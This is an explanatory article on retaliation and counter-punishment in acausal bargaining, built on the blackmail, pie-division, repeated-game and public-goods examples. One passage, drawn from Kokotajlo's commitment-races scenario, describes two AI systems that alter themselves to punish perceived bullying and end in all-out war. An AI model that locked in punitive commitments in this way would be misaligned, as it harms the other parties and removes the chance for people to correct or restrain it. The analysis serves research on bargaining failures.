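# Retaliation against punishers in acausal bargaining: when it leaves both sides worse off

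## What are threats, punishments and acausal bargains?

In game theory, two agents face a bargaining problem when several agreements would leave both better off than no agreement, but each agent prefers a different one. They usually bargain by exchanging messages, such as offers, refusals and warnings. In acausal bargaining, the agents never communicate, and nothing one does physically affects the other. They reach a division of benefits, or fail to, only because each has a model of the other good enough to work out what it would do.

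An agent in an acausal bargain may adopt a policy of punishing unfair demands, expecting that another agent who foresees the punishment will ask for less. The other agent may adopt a policy of punishing anyone who punishes it, for much the same reason. Either policy can benefit the agent that adopts it if the other gives way. If neither does, each punishment triggers the next, and both agents can end up worse off than if they had never bargained. These ideas come partly from the economics of threats, which took shape in the 1950s, and partly from more recent work on how an agent should decide when others can predict its decisions.

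### Payoffs, policies and commitments

A payoff is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, whatever the agent cares about. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation, including how it responds to the other agent's policy. A commitment is a policy, or part of one, that the agent will carry out even when doing so now lowers its payoff.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An agent can gain by giving up options, even ones it could simply have ignored, if another party sees it do so. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit achieves nothing if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit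 $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller, who can see the bet, must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

The trick works only if the seller learns of the commitment and has not already made one. Schelling imagined the two bargaining by letter, with each letter binding its writer once signed. If the buyer signs a letter refusing to pay more than $16,000 while the seller's letter insisting on $19,000 is already in the post, no sale takes place, although every price in between would have suited them both.

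The buyer's limit holds whatever the seller does, but other commitments are conditional on the other side's behaviour. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) point out in *Commitment and Extortion* that threats must be conditional, because someone who will suffer the harm in any case has no reason to comply. A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the harm leaves the threatener worse off or no better off. The last condition separates threats from plain information. A shop that announces it will match a rival's price cut, and would profit from doing so, is only describing its own incentives. A union that promises a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour is making a threat. Theorists disagree about the cases in between.

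Punishment means lowering another agent's payoff because of what it did, demanded or committed to. Retaliation is narrower: punishing an agent because it punished you, or because it carried out a threat against you. (Writers on nuclear strategy use the word more loosely, for striking back at any attack.)

### The baron and the countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of how a threat can benefit the person who makes it. Armstrong credited the model to the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the example, Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. The countess first chooses whether to pay the baron for his silence, and he then chooses whether to reveal the affair. If he reveals it, they each lose 100. Any payment transfers 10 from her to him.

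| Payoffs (baron, countess) | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals | (-90, -110) | (-100, -100) |
| He stays silent | (10, -10) | (0, 0) |

The countess has two options, while the baron has four because he acts second and can let his action depend on hers. Armstrong calls the baron's conditional plans tactics, and each is a policy in the sense above. If the countess knows which tactic the baron has adopted and assumes that her choice won't change it, she picks the option that gives her the higher payoff.

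| Baron's tactic | Her payoff if she pays | Her payoff if she does not | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anti-blackmail": reveal only if she pays | -110 | 0 | Does not pay | (0, 0) |
| "Blabbermouth": reveal whatever she does | -110 | -100 | Does not pay | (-100, -100) |
| "Not-a-word": stay silent whatever she does | -10 | 0 | Does not pay | (0, 0) |
| "Blackmail": reveal only if she does not pay | -10 | -100 | Pays | (10, -10) |

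Only "blackmail" benefits the baron. It works because it makes refusing harmful to the countess and leaves her a less harmful alternative, while each of the other three tactics lacks one of these features. The baron foresees this and chooses blackmail, so the countess pays and nobody hears about the affair.

The outcome depends heavily on the countess treating the baron's tactic as fixed. Armstrong, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, calls the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage, and two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other.

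### Bargaining without contact

In the story, the baron and the countess are in causal contact, since money changes hands. Agents without such contact can still gain or lose from each other's actions, because an agent can care about things it will never encounter. People care about suffering in distant countries and in the past, for example. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on LessWrong, describes two agents, one whose goals need mainly time and one whose goals need mainly space. If the first is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, and the second is in the opposite situation, each can do little for its own goals but a good deal for the other's. Both therefore gain when each works for the other's goals. Agents can also harm each other this way, since each can bring about, in its own surroundings, things that the other would hate.

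In an acausal bargain, agent A works out agent B's policy, either from B's source code, if A has it, or from what A knows about how such agents reason. B works out A's policy in the same way. A's policy might be to help B if B's policy is to help A, and to do nothing for B otherwise, and B might have the same policy towards A. Each agent then acts on its own, without any message passing between them, but its action depends on what the other would do. Punishment has to work this way too. Neither agent can watch what the other does and then react, so A can punish B only for what A has worked out about B.

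This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because A's model of B contains B's model of A, and so on. Armstrong's baron avoids it by assuming, whenever he considers a tactic, that the countess models him as having that tactic, and then asking how she would respond. Computer programs can avoid it another way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how this works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players who know nothing of each other's reasoning defect. But two programs that can read each other's source code and search for proofs about what the other will do can provably cooperate without becoming exploitable, even if they aren't copies of each other. Researchers have since checked such proofs by machine.

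None of this requires influence that runs backwards in time or across space, as Newcomb's problem helps to show. A predictor who is right 99 times in 100 has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box holding $1,000. An agent who considers only what its choice can cause takes both boxes, since the contents are already settled and the second box always adds $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends instead that the agent treat its decision and the prediction as two results of the same reasoning. On that view, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. In acausal bargaining, each side both predicts the other and is predicted by it. An agent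 therefore can't count on collecting the benefit and backing out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor will have foreseen that too.

Agents have to settle who gets how much whether or not they are in contact. Treutlein argues in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that agents who cooperate purely because their decisions are linked face a bargaining problem like any other, since many compromises are possible and they must arrive at the same one. Having to agree on a division gives agents a motive to push for a larger share and to punish others who do.

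### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

A punisher benefits through the other agent's beliefs about its policy, as when the countess pays because of what she believes the baron would do. The punisher is worse off only if it has to carry out the punishment. As long as the countess is sure to pay, the baron can threaten something as terrible as he likes. Armstrong notes that the baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace and it would make no difference, provided he could still commit to it. Schelling had similarly observed that a deterrent threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

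The credibility problem is that the countess may have no reason to believe the baron's threat. Suppose she does not pay. The baron can now reveal the affair and get -100, or stay silent and get 0. Revealing it can no longer influence her decision, and as Schelling remarked of failed threats in general, both sides would now like to undo the commitment. If the baron judges his options only by their future causal effects, he stays silent. The countess can work this out beforehand, so she never pays, and the threat is worthless from the start. Standard game theory rules out any solution that relies on a player acting against its own interest when the time comes. Harrenstein and colleagues trace that requirement to an argument by the economist Reinhard Selten, who called such threats incredible.

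People get around the problem with contracts, reputations and visible anger. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a harder case, in which a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to strike back, and only if it really intends to do so. David Gauthier denied that it could be rational to form that intention but irrational to act on it. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued that if forming the intention serves the agent best, then both the intention and the intended act are rational, even though the act itself does the agent no good. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1994 theory still counted it as rational to keep a promise to cooperate, but no longer to carry out a threat.

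Wei Dai proposed a more thorough version of the idea in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its starting beliefs, even after learning things that make following it harmful to the agent. So when it sees that the countess has refused, it does what that policy prescribes instead of choosing whatever would be best from then on.

Let p be the probability, by the baron's starting beliefs, that a countess who models him as a blackmailer will pay. The "blackmail" tactic is then worth 10p - 100(1 - p) to him, against zero for "not-a-word", so blackmail is better when p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If he would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by revealing the affair, he would need to be about 99 per cent sure, so the size of a threat matters to the threatener whenever the threat might fail. An updateless baron who is 95 per cent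 sure adopts the tactic, and in the one case in twenty where the countess refuses, he reveals the affair and loses 100. His policy was still a good choice ex ante, judged by what he believed when he chose it, although ex post, judged by what happened, it lost him 100 and gained him nothing.

Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the approach. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses their favourite counterexample, which concerns functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory. The theory tells an agent to pick up a box that it can see contains a live bomb, because an almost infallible predictor would not normally have put a bomb there for an agent with that policy. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls such advice insane. The post suggests thinking of updatelessness as a standing resolution to do whatever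 one would have wanted to commit to in advance. That makes the behaviour easier to understand, but an agent who runs into the bad case is harmed just as much.

The countess can also benefit from committing in advance. If the baron would threaten only a countess who was going to pay, then a policy of never paying gets her 0 instead of -10, and an updateless countess will stick to it even if he threatens her anyway. In Armstrong's story, her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, can also announce that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or talks. If the baron takes that threat as fixed, he keeps quiet. But the countess could make such a threat herself, and the baron could commit in turn to punish any attempt to stop him. Each would be counting on the other to give way. What happens if both commit to punish and neither gives way?

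## Why punish a punisher, and how can that leave both sides worse off?

If the baron and the countess both hold firm, he reveals the affair and they each lose 100. The countess could also have committed to harming him in return. Once the affair is public, harming him does her no good and may leave her worse off. The commitment can help her only by influencing a baron who, before threatening anyone, works out how she would respond.

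### What retaliation does to the baron's sums

The baron gains 10 if the countess pays and loses 100 if she refuses, so his threat benefits him on average only if q, the share of countesses who refuse, is below 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent.

Now suppose that every countess who refuses also retaliates if the baron carries out his threat. She exposes his debts, which lowers his payoff by a further 50 and hers by a further 20, because she has to hire lawyers and loses friends. His threat is now worth 10(1 - q) - 150q, and the limit falls to 10/160, or about 6.3 per cent. A baron who expects 8 per cent of countesses to refuse now keeps quiet, but one who expects 5 per cent still makes the threat. When he meets a refusal, the payoffs are (-150, -120) instead of (-100, -100).

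The table gives their average combined loss per encounter. A payment moves 10 from her to him, so it doesn't change the total.

| Share who refuse | Joint loss without retaliation | Joint loss with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 (he threatens) | 13.5 (he threatens) |
| 8 per cent | 16 (he threatens) | 0 (he does not) |
| 12 per cent | 0 (he does not) | 0 (he does not) |

Retaliation on this scale changes the baron's decision only when between 6.3 and 9.1 per cent of countesses refuse. If fewer refuse, he threatens anyway and retaliation makes the clashes worse. He wouldn't make the threat if more refused, even without retaliation. Harsher retaliation can deter him at lower rates of refusal, but the loss it must inflict rises quickly. To deter a baron who expects 5 per cent to refuse, that loss has to be more than 90, and at 1 per cent it has to be more than 890.

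*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that if a target is certain to answer a threat with a counterthreat, the effect is the same as if the original threat did more harm to both sides. In its example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys the $10,000 he owns, at a cost of $500 to herself. Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of hers and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in response, the effect is the same as if Alice's button cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, measures how attractive a threat is partly by dividing what the threatener can gain by what it can lose. Bob's button cuts that ratio from 2 to 0.4. Without the button, Alice profits on average if fewer than two-thirds of targets like Bob refuse. With it, she profits only if fewer than about 29 per cent do.

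The same essay suggests that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1. The baron's is 0.1 before anyone retaliates, so he can profit only because he is nearly certain of payment. The essay uses nuclear powers as an example of how retaliation keeps the ratio low. Either side in the cold war could have done enormous harm to the other with little direct loss to itself, yet "give us money or we drop a bomb" would have been a foolish demand, because the other side could drop one too.

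Retaliation also works against the countess by changing her own choice. In a series of lectures on coercion in 1959, the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked when a victim should give in. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* explains that the victim should comply when the chance of punishment is above a critical probability. If the victim loses 20 by complying, 100 by defying a threat that the threatener then carries out, and nothing by defying a bluff, that probability is one in five. The countess loses 10 by paying and 100 if she is exposed, so her critical probability is 10 per cent. If she has committed to retaliate, her total loss from exposure is 120, and the figure drops to about 8.3 per cent. A countess who isn't sure that the baron means it now has slightly more reason to pay. Each one who pays for that reason lowers q, which makes the threat more attractive again.

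Like the baron, she also has trouble making her threat believable, since she would lose 20 by carrying it out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to address this problem: binding oneself, putting up forfeits, leaving the other side unsure what would be rational, and seeming irrational. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to a counterthreat than to extortion. That may well be true of people, but an updateless agent doesn't need a commitment to be psychologically easy in order to make it.

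### From one reprisal to a chain

So far, the baron reveals the affair, the countess exposes his debts, and neither does anything more. But he has the same reason she does to commit to answering harm with harm. He may think that 10 was a modest price for his silence and that exposing his debts was an attack. If he has also committed to answering attacks, he now has to retaliate, and then so does she.

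In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that reach this position though neither intends to bully anyone. Each thinks about game theory for a while, then alters itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair division, as bullying, while the other uses a rival formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each makes a reasonable demand that the other has committed to punishing, and they end up in all-out war.

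People often picture such a clash as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* treats blackmail as an example. A victim who gives in loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1, but if neither yields, they both lose 10. The first to commit wins against a rational opponent, but if both commit, they crash. Because each driver has only two actions, the crash is equally bad whether they wanted very different things or nearly agreed. In most bargains, an agent can vary how much it asks for and how severely it punishes, so a clash may be mild.

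### The pie example

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* bases its optimism on this possibility. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The post first argued that agents would have time to think before committing. Within days, its author lost confidence in that argument, but still held that a small conflict between two commitments need not grow into a disaster.

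In the post's example, two sides divide a pie of 100 units, and each chooses its commitment without seeing the other's. If both commit to taking 49, both are happy. For larger gaps, the post proposes backup commitments that share out whatever is left over. If both commit to taking 51, their demands exceed the pie. Each side then allows the other 49 and destroys anything the other holds above that. It also destroys half a unit of the other's pie for every unit its own share falls short of 51.

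Both sides start with 50. Each destroys one unit of the other's pie to bring the other down to the allowance, which leaves them with 49 each. Each is now two units short of its demand, so each destroys one more unit, leaving 48. Each responds to the extra unit of shortfall by destroying another half unit, which leaves 47.5, and the next step leaves 47.25. The cuts keep halving, and the holdings settle at 47. The two sides have destroyed six units of pie in total, although their combined demands exceeded the pie by only two.

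According to the post, both sides can jump straight to 47 instead of going through the steps one at a time. In an acausal bargain they would have to, since neither sees the other's reprisals. The pie stands for whatever each side could do for the other, and destroying some of it might just mean using one's own resources in a way the other side values less.

### How overlap and retaliation combine

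The post gives only this case. The formulas below follow from its rule with a little algebra, but they are not taken from the post or any other published source.

Let D be what each side demands, so each allows the other A = 100 - D. The two demands together exceed the pie by k = D - A, which is the overlap. Let g be the retaliation rate, the units a side destroys for each unit it falls short of its demand. In the example, D is 51, A is 49, k is 2 and g is 0.5.

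Once each side has enforced its allowance, both hold A and both are k short. Each therefore destroys gk of the other's pie. That leaves both a further gk short, which calls for another g²k of destruction, then g³k, and so on. If g is below 1, these amounts add up to gk/(1 - g). Hence:

- each side ends with A - gk/(1 - g);
- the total waste is k(1 + g)/(1 - g), up to a maximum of 100.

With k = 2 and g = 0.5, the waste is 6, as before. Raising g to 0.9 with the same overlap increases the waste to 38 and leaves each side with 31. If both sides demand 70, the overlap is 40, and at g = 0.5 the formula gives a waste of 120, which is more than the total available, so both sides are left with nothing.

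| Retaliation rate g | Waste for each unit of overlap | Waste if both demand 51 | Demand by both sides at which nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 66.7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 14 | 57.1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 38 | 52.6 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 100 | 50.3 |

Whether a small overlap stays harmless depends at least as much on the retaliation rate as on the size of the overlap. The post's half-unit rule is quite lenient. At a rate of g = 0.9, the same two sides, each wanting one unit more than an even split, would have lost over a third of the pie. Superintelligent agents may guess each other's demands well, as the post predicts, but at g = 0.99 guessing well would mean coming within about a quarter of a unit of 50.

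Kokotajlo's two systems show how a larger overlap can arise between agents that both want to be fair. His post gives no figures, so suppose that two agents divide 100 units and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 100 for the first agent and 50 for the second, so the first gets 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each agent demands its share under the formula that favours it, the demands are 66.7 and 50, and they overlap by 16.7.

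When two agents make different demands but retaliate at the same rate g, each ends up k/(1 - g) short of its own demand. At a rate of one half, that shortfall is 33.3 units here. The first agent gets 33.3 and the second gets 16.7, so half of the total is lost. The first agent would have got 50 by accepting the second's formula, and the second would have got 33.3 by accepting the first's. The clash therefore leaves the first with two thirds of what it could have had by giving in, and the second with half.

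### When the damage does not settle

At a retaliation rate of 1, the cuts no longer shrink. If both sides demand 51, each loses two units per round and has nothing left after 25 rounds. If both demand 50.01, they also lose everything, but it takes about 2,500 rounds. At this rate or higher, the size of the overlap affects only how many rounds it takes to lose everything.

The two sides need not retaliate at the same rate. Suppose that for each unit of damage it suffers, a mild side destroys g1 units of the other side's pie and a harsh side destroys g2. One unit of damage to the harsh side then leads it to destroy g2 units of the mild side's pie, and the mild side destroys g1 times g2 units in return. Each full exchange multiplies the damage by g1 times g2, so the damage dies out only if that product is below 1. One side can therefore retaliate at a rate well above 1 without a catastrophe,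 as long as the other is restrained enough.

If both sides demand 51, and the mild side retaliates at a rate of 0.2 and the harsh side at a rate of 2, the mild side ends with 41 and the harsh side with 47. Both would have ended with 48.5 if the harsh side had also used 0.2, so its higher rate left it 1.5 units worse off and the mild side 7.5 units worse off. With rates of 0.5 and 3, the product of the rates is 1.5, so retaliation continues until the mild side has nothing. The harsh side keeps 23.5, less than half of the 49 it would have had if neither side had retaliated.

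A similar condition applies to arms races. Lewis Richardson modelled two countries whose armaments grow in response to the other's, shrink because of their own expense, and also respond to a fixed level of hostility. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe the basic requirement for stability: the product of the two self-restraint coefficients must exceed the product of the two mutual-fear coefficients. If both restraint coefficients are 1 and the overlap is treated as the fixed hostility, the shortfalls in the pie example follow a step-by-step version of Richardson's equations, and the requirement becomes that g1 times g2 is below 1.

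Faria and Martynyuk also prove that restraint may not be enough if countries react late, both to each other and to their own level of arms. Past a certain delay, arms levels swing more and more widely instead of staying in balance. This critical delay is a third of the one in an earlier analysis by Hill, and it gets shorter as fear rises. Agents that work out the end state in advance have no such lag, but agents that carry out their reprisals over time might, and any pie that one of them destroys by overshooting is permanently lost.

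Punishing can also hurt the punisher directly. Suppose a side loses c units for each unit it destroys, and counts that loss as part of its shortfall. For each unit of shortfall, it then destroys g of the other side's units and loses gc of its own. If both sides punish at the same rate, the process settles only if g(1 + c) is below 1. The countess lost 20 units to destroy 50 of the baron's, so c is 0.4 and g must be below about 0.71. The baron lost as much as he destroyed, so for two agents like him c is 1 and g must be below 0.5. The post's half-unit rule wastes only 6 units when punishers lose nothing by punishing, but it would ruin both of these agents because its g is not below that limit.

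### Why not do without retaliation?

The post argues against having each side only enforce its allowance, with g at zero, because a side might then gain by being greedy and couldn't lose by it. A side that demands 70 may meet a pushover who asks for only 30, in which case it collects 70. If it meets a side that demands 51 and never retaliates, it still keeps the 49 that side allows, the same as if it had demanded 51.

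This holds, for example, when a modest side demands 51, a greedy side demands 70, and whichever side retaliates does so at a rate of 0.5.

| Who retaliates | Modest side ends with | Greedy side ends with | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 49 | 21 |
| Only the modest side | 30 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Only the greedy side | 19.5 | 49 | 31.5 |
| Both | 9 | 28 | 63 |

When the modest side retaliates, the greedy side loses by being greedy. If both retaliate, the greedy side ends with 28, whereas a demand of 51 would have left it with 47. But the modest side, which was in the right by most people's standards, ends with 9 instead of 30. In the table, neither side ever gains from its own retaliation once the demands are fixed. At best its payoff stays the same, and if the other side retaliates too, its payoff falls. Retaliation can help a side only earlier, by persuading the other side to demand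 less.

The rate of retaliation needed to deter greedy demands depends on how many opponents are pushovers, meaning they would give way to such a demand. Let f be the share of pushovers, suppose the rest demand 51, and let everyone who clashes retaliate at rate g. Each extra unit demanded gains one unit against a pushover and loses g/(1 - g) units against anyone else, so a greedy demand does better on average only if f is greater than g. At a rate of 0.5, a demand of 70 beats a demand of 51 only if more than half of opponents are pushovers.

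That result supports the post's view that some retaliation is necessary, but it also shows why a mild rate may not be enough. If nine in ten opponents are pushovers, only a rate of 0.9 or more makes greed unprofitable. A rate of 0.9 also multiplies the damage when two firm demands meet, with each unit of overlap destroying 19 units of pie.

A greedy side that doesn't retaliate when punished does much better in a clash, getting 38.5 instead of 28, and leaves the modest side with 30 instead of 9. This restraint weakens the deterrent somewhat. When the modest side retaliates at 0.5, greed becomes worthwhile once a third of opponents are pushovers, rather than half. Still, most of the destruction in the last row comes from punishing the punisher. But a side demanding 70 may not think of itself as greedy, as Kokotajlo's two systems illustrate.

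### What the model assumes

The formulas treat retaliation as proportional to the shortfall. Real agents might ignore small losses and retaliate disproportionately against large ones, in which case the conflict would settle if the overlap were small but keep escalating if it were slightly larger. Their retaliation might also have a limit. Faria and Martynyuk build one into their model of hostility, on the optimistic assumption that even hatred has a saturation point. A punishment whose size does not depend on the damage suffered would break the chain of retaliation.

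When agents are only dividing a pie, their losses are limited because nobody can hold less than nothing. Threats can push agents well below zero, as happened to both the baron and the countess. An agent that can create things another agent hates can keep doing harm after nothing worth sharing is left. Without a limit on losses, a process that fails to settle has no natural end until the agents run out of means to punish.

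Each side must also judge its losses correctly. Suppose both demand exactly 50, so their demands don't overlap, but each believes it is one unit worse off than it really is. Each retaliates for the imagined loss, which causes real losses that prompt further retaliation. Each side ends up one unit short at a retaliation rate of 0.5, and nine units short at 0.9. Agents that only model each other cannot inspect any actual damage, so their estimates of it can be no better than their models.

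Finally, neither side in the model can stop retaliating. In the original example, a side that gave up retaliating would have 48 instead of 47, and the other side would have 49. If both gave it up, they would have 49 each. A commitment rules this out by definition, and there may be a reason to want that. A reader who commented on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, not whatever remains of the agent that made it. Accepting a loss now can be worthwhile if a policy of doing so makes unfair demands rarer. An agent known to stop as soon as retaliation would leave it worse off would get 48, but it would meet more opponents who demanded 70.

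## What happens in repeated games and experiments when the punished can strike back?

In the pie example, each side treats the other's punishment as one more loss to avenge, so every reprisal leads to another. Players who meet many times can avoid this by treating resistance to a punishment as a new offence, which brings the same punishment again but no harsher one. In the 1980s, game theorists worked out the conditions under which self-interested players would follow such a rule. The results were much less orderly in later experiments, where hundreds of students played for money and could punish each other and strike back.

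### How a punishment can stay the same size

Players usually lose something by punishing, so they need a reason to do it. Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein gave one for players who care as much about the distant future as about the present. The players punish an offender, then anyone who didn't take part, then anyone who didn't help punish those non-participants, and so on without end. The penalties may have to grow at each level.

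*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that this can fail when players discount the future. A discount factor of 0.8 means that a unit of payoff in the next round is worth 0.8 units now. It can also represent an 80 per cent chance that there will be a next round. In the paper's example, a player who holds an offender to a payoff of 0 gets -2 in every round of the punishment. Because punishers suffer more than the offender, they will punish only if threatened with something worse, and whoever has to carry out that threat must face a still bigger one. But at a discount factor of 0.8, losing one unit in every future round is only as bad as losing four units now. Beyond a certain length, making a punishment longer hardly makes it worse, so the threats can't keep growing as they would need to.

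According to Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, self-interested players who can sustain an outcome with an elaborate system of punishments can also sustain it with a single fixed punishment for each player. That punishment follows any offence by the player, large or small, and starts again if the player resists it.

Suppose two players normally get 3 each per round by cooperating, and either can get 5 for one round by grabbing more than their share. The agreed punishment lasts one round, in which the offender submits and gets -1, while the punisher gets 2 because punishing takes effort. An offender who resists gets 0 instead of -1, and a punisher who lets the offence pass gets the usual 3. Grabbing, resisting and letting an offence pass all count as offences, and whoever commits one is punished in the next round, getting -1 instead of 3. At a discount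 factor of 0.8, losing 4 next round is equivalent to losing 3.2 now.

| Offence | Gain now | Loss next round, at 0.8 | Discount factor needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Resisting punishment | 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Failing to punish | 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 |

No player gains by committing an offence, so the scheme is self-enforcing. An offender who submits gets -1 now and 3 in every later round, for a total worth of 11, while one who resists forever gets 0. If someone grabs, the pair lose 5 units between them in the punishment round and then go back to normal.

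Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for two sufficiently patient players, a scheme of this kind can support any division that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them. After an offence, each player limits the other's payoff as much as possible for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original arrangement. Any departure from the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the scheme also gives the punishers a small permanent bonus after the punishment ends.

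### What keeps the scheme stable

The players must agree about who committed the last offence. If each of the two players in the example believes that the other grabbed first, each will try to punish and expect the other to submit. Both will meet resistance and restart the punishment, so the restart rule that keeps the conflict short when the facts are clear will make it last for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin contrast their result with earlier work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin on players who cannot observe each other's moves directly and see only outcomes that depend partly on chance. In that case, even very patient players may be unable to achieve every such division.

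To agree about the facts, the players must also agree about the rule. The theorem covers both equal and unequal divisions, so it doesn't determine which one the players should enforce. If two players enforce different divisions, each will regard the other as the offender.

The offender must also do better by submitting to punishment than by holding out. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof limits how long the punishment lasts, so that an offender who accepts it and then returns to cooperation does better than one held to the minimum payoff forever. An endless punishment would give the offender no reason to submit.

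Finally, the scheme needs future rounds in which players can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender equally. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which this is impossible because all three always receive the same payoff, and the scheme fails however patient the players are. Cooperation can also fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma if both players know which round is the last. Neither loses anything by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing a player who would punish regardless can restore cooperation for most of a long game.

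Abreu's result applies to games in which players move simultaneously in each round. Mailath's *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* gives examples in which players move in turn within a round, and the punishment sometimes has to depend on what the offender did as well as who the offender was.

### When people can take revenge

Most experiments on retaliation use a public-goods game. Four people each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. Members earn 32 each if all four contribute everything and 20 each if nobody contributes. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that contributions rise sharply when people can pay to reduce the earnings of others in the group, but nobody in their experiment could tell who had punished them.

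In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a stage in which people learned who had punished them and could punish those people in return (counter-punishment). The experiment had 84 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, and its main sessions compared this game with one that had no punishment. When groups changed every round, people retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of these counter-punishments were as large as the original punishment, and 13 per cent were larger.

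In the three sessions with changing groups, average contributions were 3.97, 3.55 and 3.24 tokens without punishment, and 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83 tokens when people could punish and retaliate. The paper reports an overall rise of 5 per cent, but its session averages give a rise of about 40 per cent, from 3.6 tokens to 5.0. In a control session where people could punish but not retaliate, they contributed an average of 10.4 tokens. In the last round, contributions were about 3 tokens where retaliation was possible and more than 9 where it was not. The journal version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), concludes that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, that cooperation broke down as a result, and that groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

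This design allowed revenge but did not let anyone punish people who had failed to punish, and the theory relies on that kind of punishment. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separated revenge from the punishment of non-punishers by varying what people learned after the first round of punishment. They assigned 120 students in Rennes to fixed groups of four for 20 periods, with six groups under each set of rules. Each punishment point took away a tenth of what the target had earned in the contribution stage.

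| Rules | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishment points per person per period |
|---|---|---|
| One round of punishment | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Second round, but nobody learns who punished them | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Second round, everyone sees all punishments | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Second round, people see only who punished them | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Five rounds, everyone sees all punishments | 9.9 | 4.1 |

People punished those who had been too lenient on free riders. Consistent with the theory, lenient members who were punished for it punished more in the next period. But the resulting rise in contributions was too small to distinguish from chance, while the fall caused by revenge was large. When people could see only who had punished them, they used the second round for revenge, and the people they punished then punished less in the next period. Average earnings in that condition were 19.94 tokens, about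 what the group would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

With five rounds of punishment, average earnings stayed below 20 throughout and were negative in the early periods. Punishment took away about 41 per cent of what people had earned from the contribution stage, not counting what the punishers paid. In one exchange, player A had contributed 12 tokens and player D nothing, which left D ahead by 32.8 tokens to 20.8. A gave D five punishment points, D gave one back, A replied with three, D with two, and A with two more. A's ten points wiped out all of D's tokens, and D's three took about 6 from A, who also had to pay for the ten points.

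### When people avoid feuds

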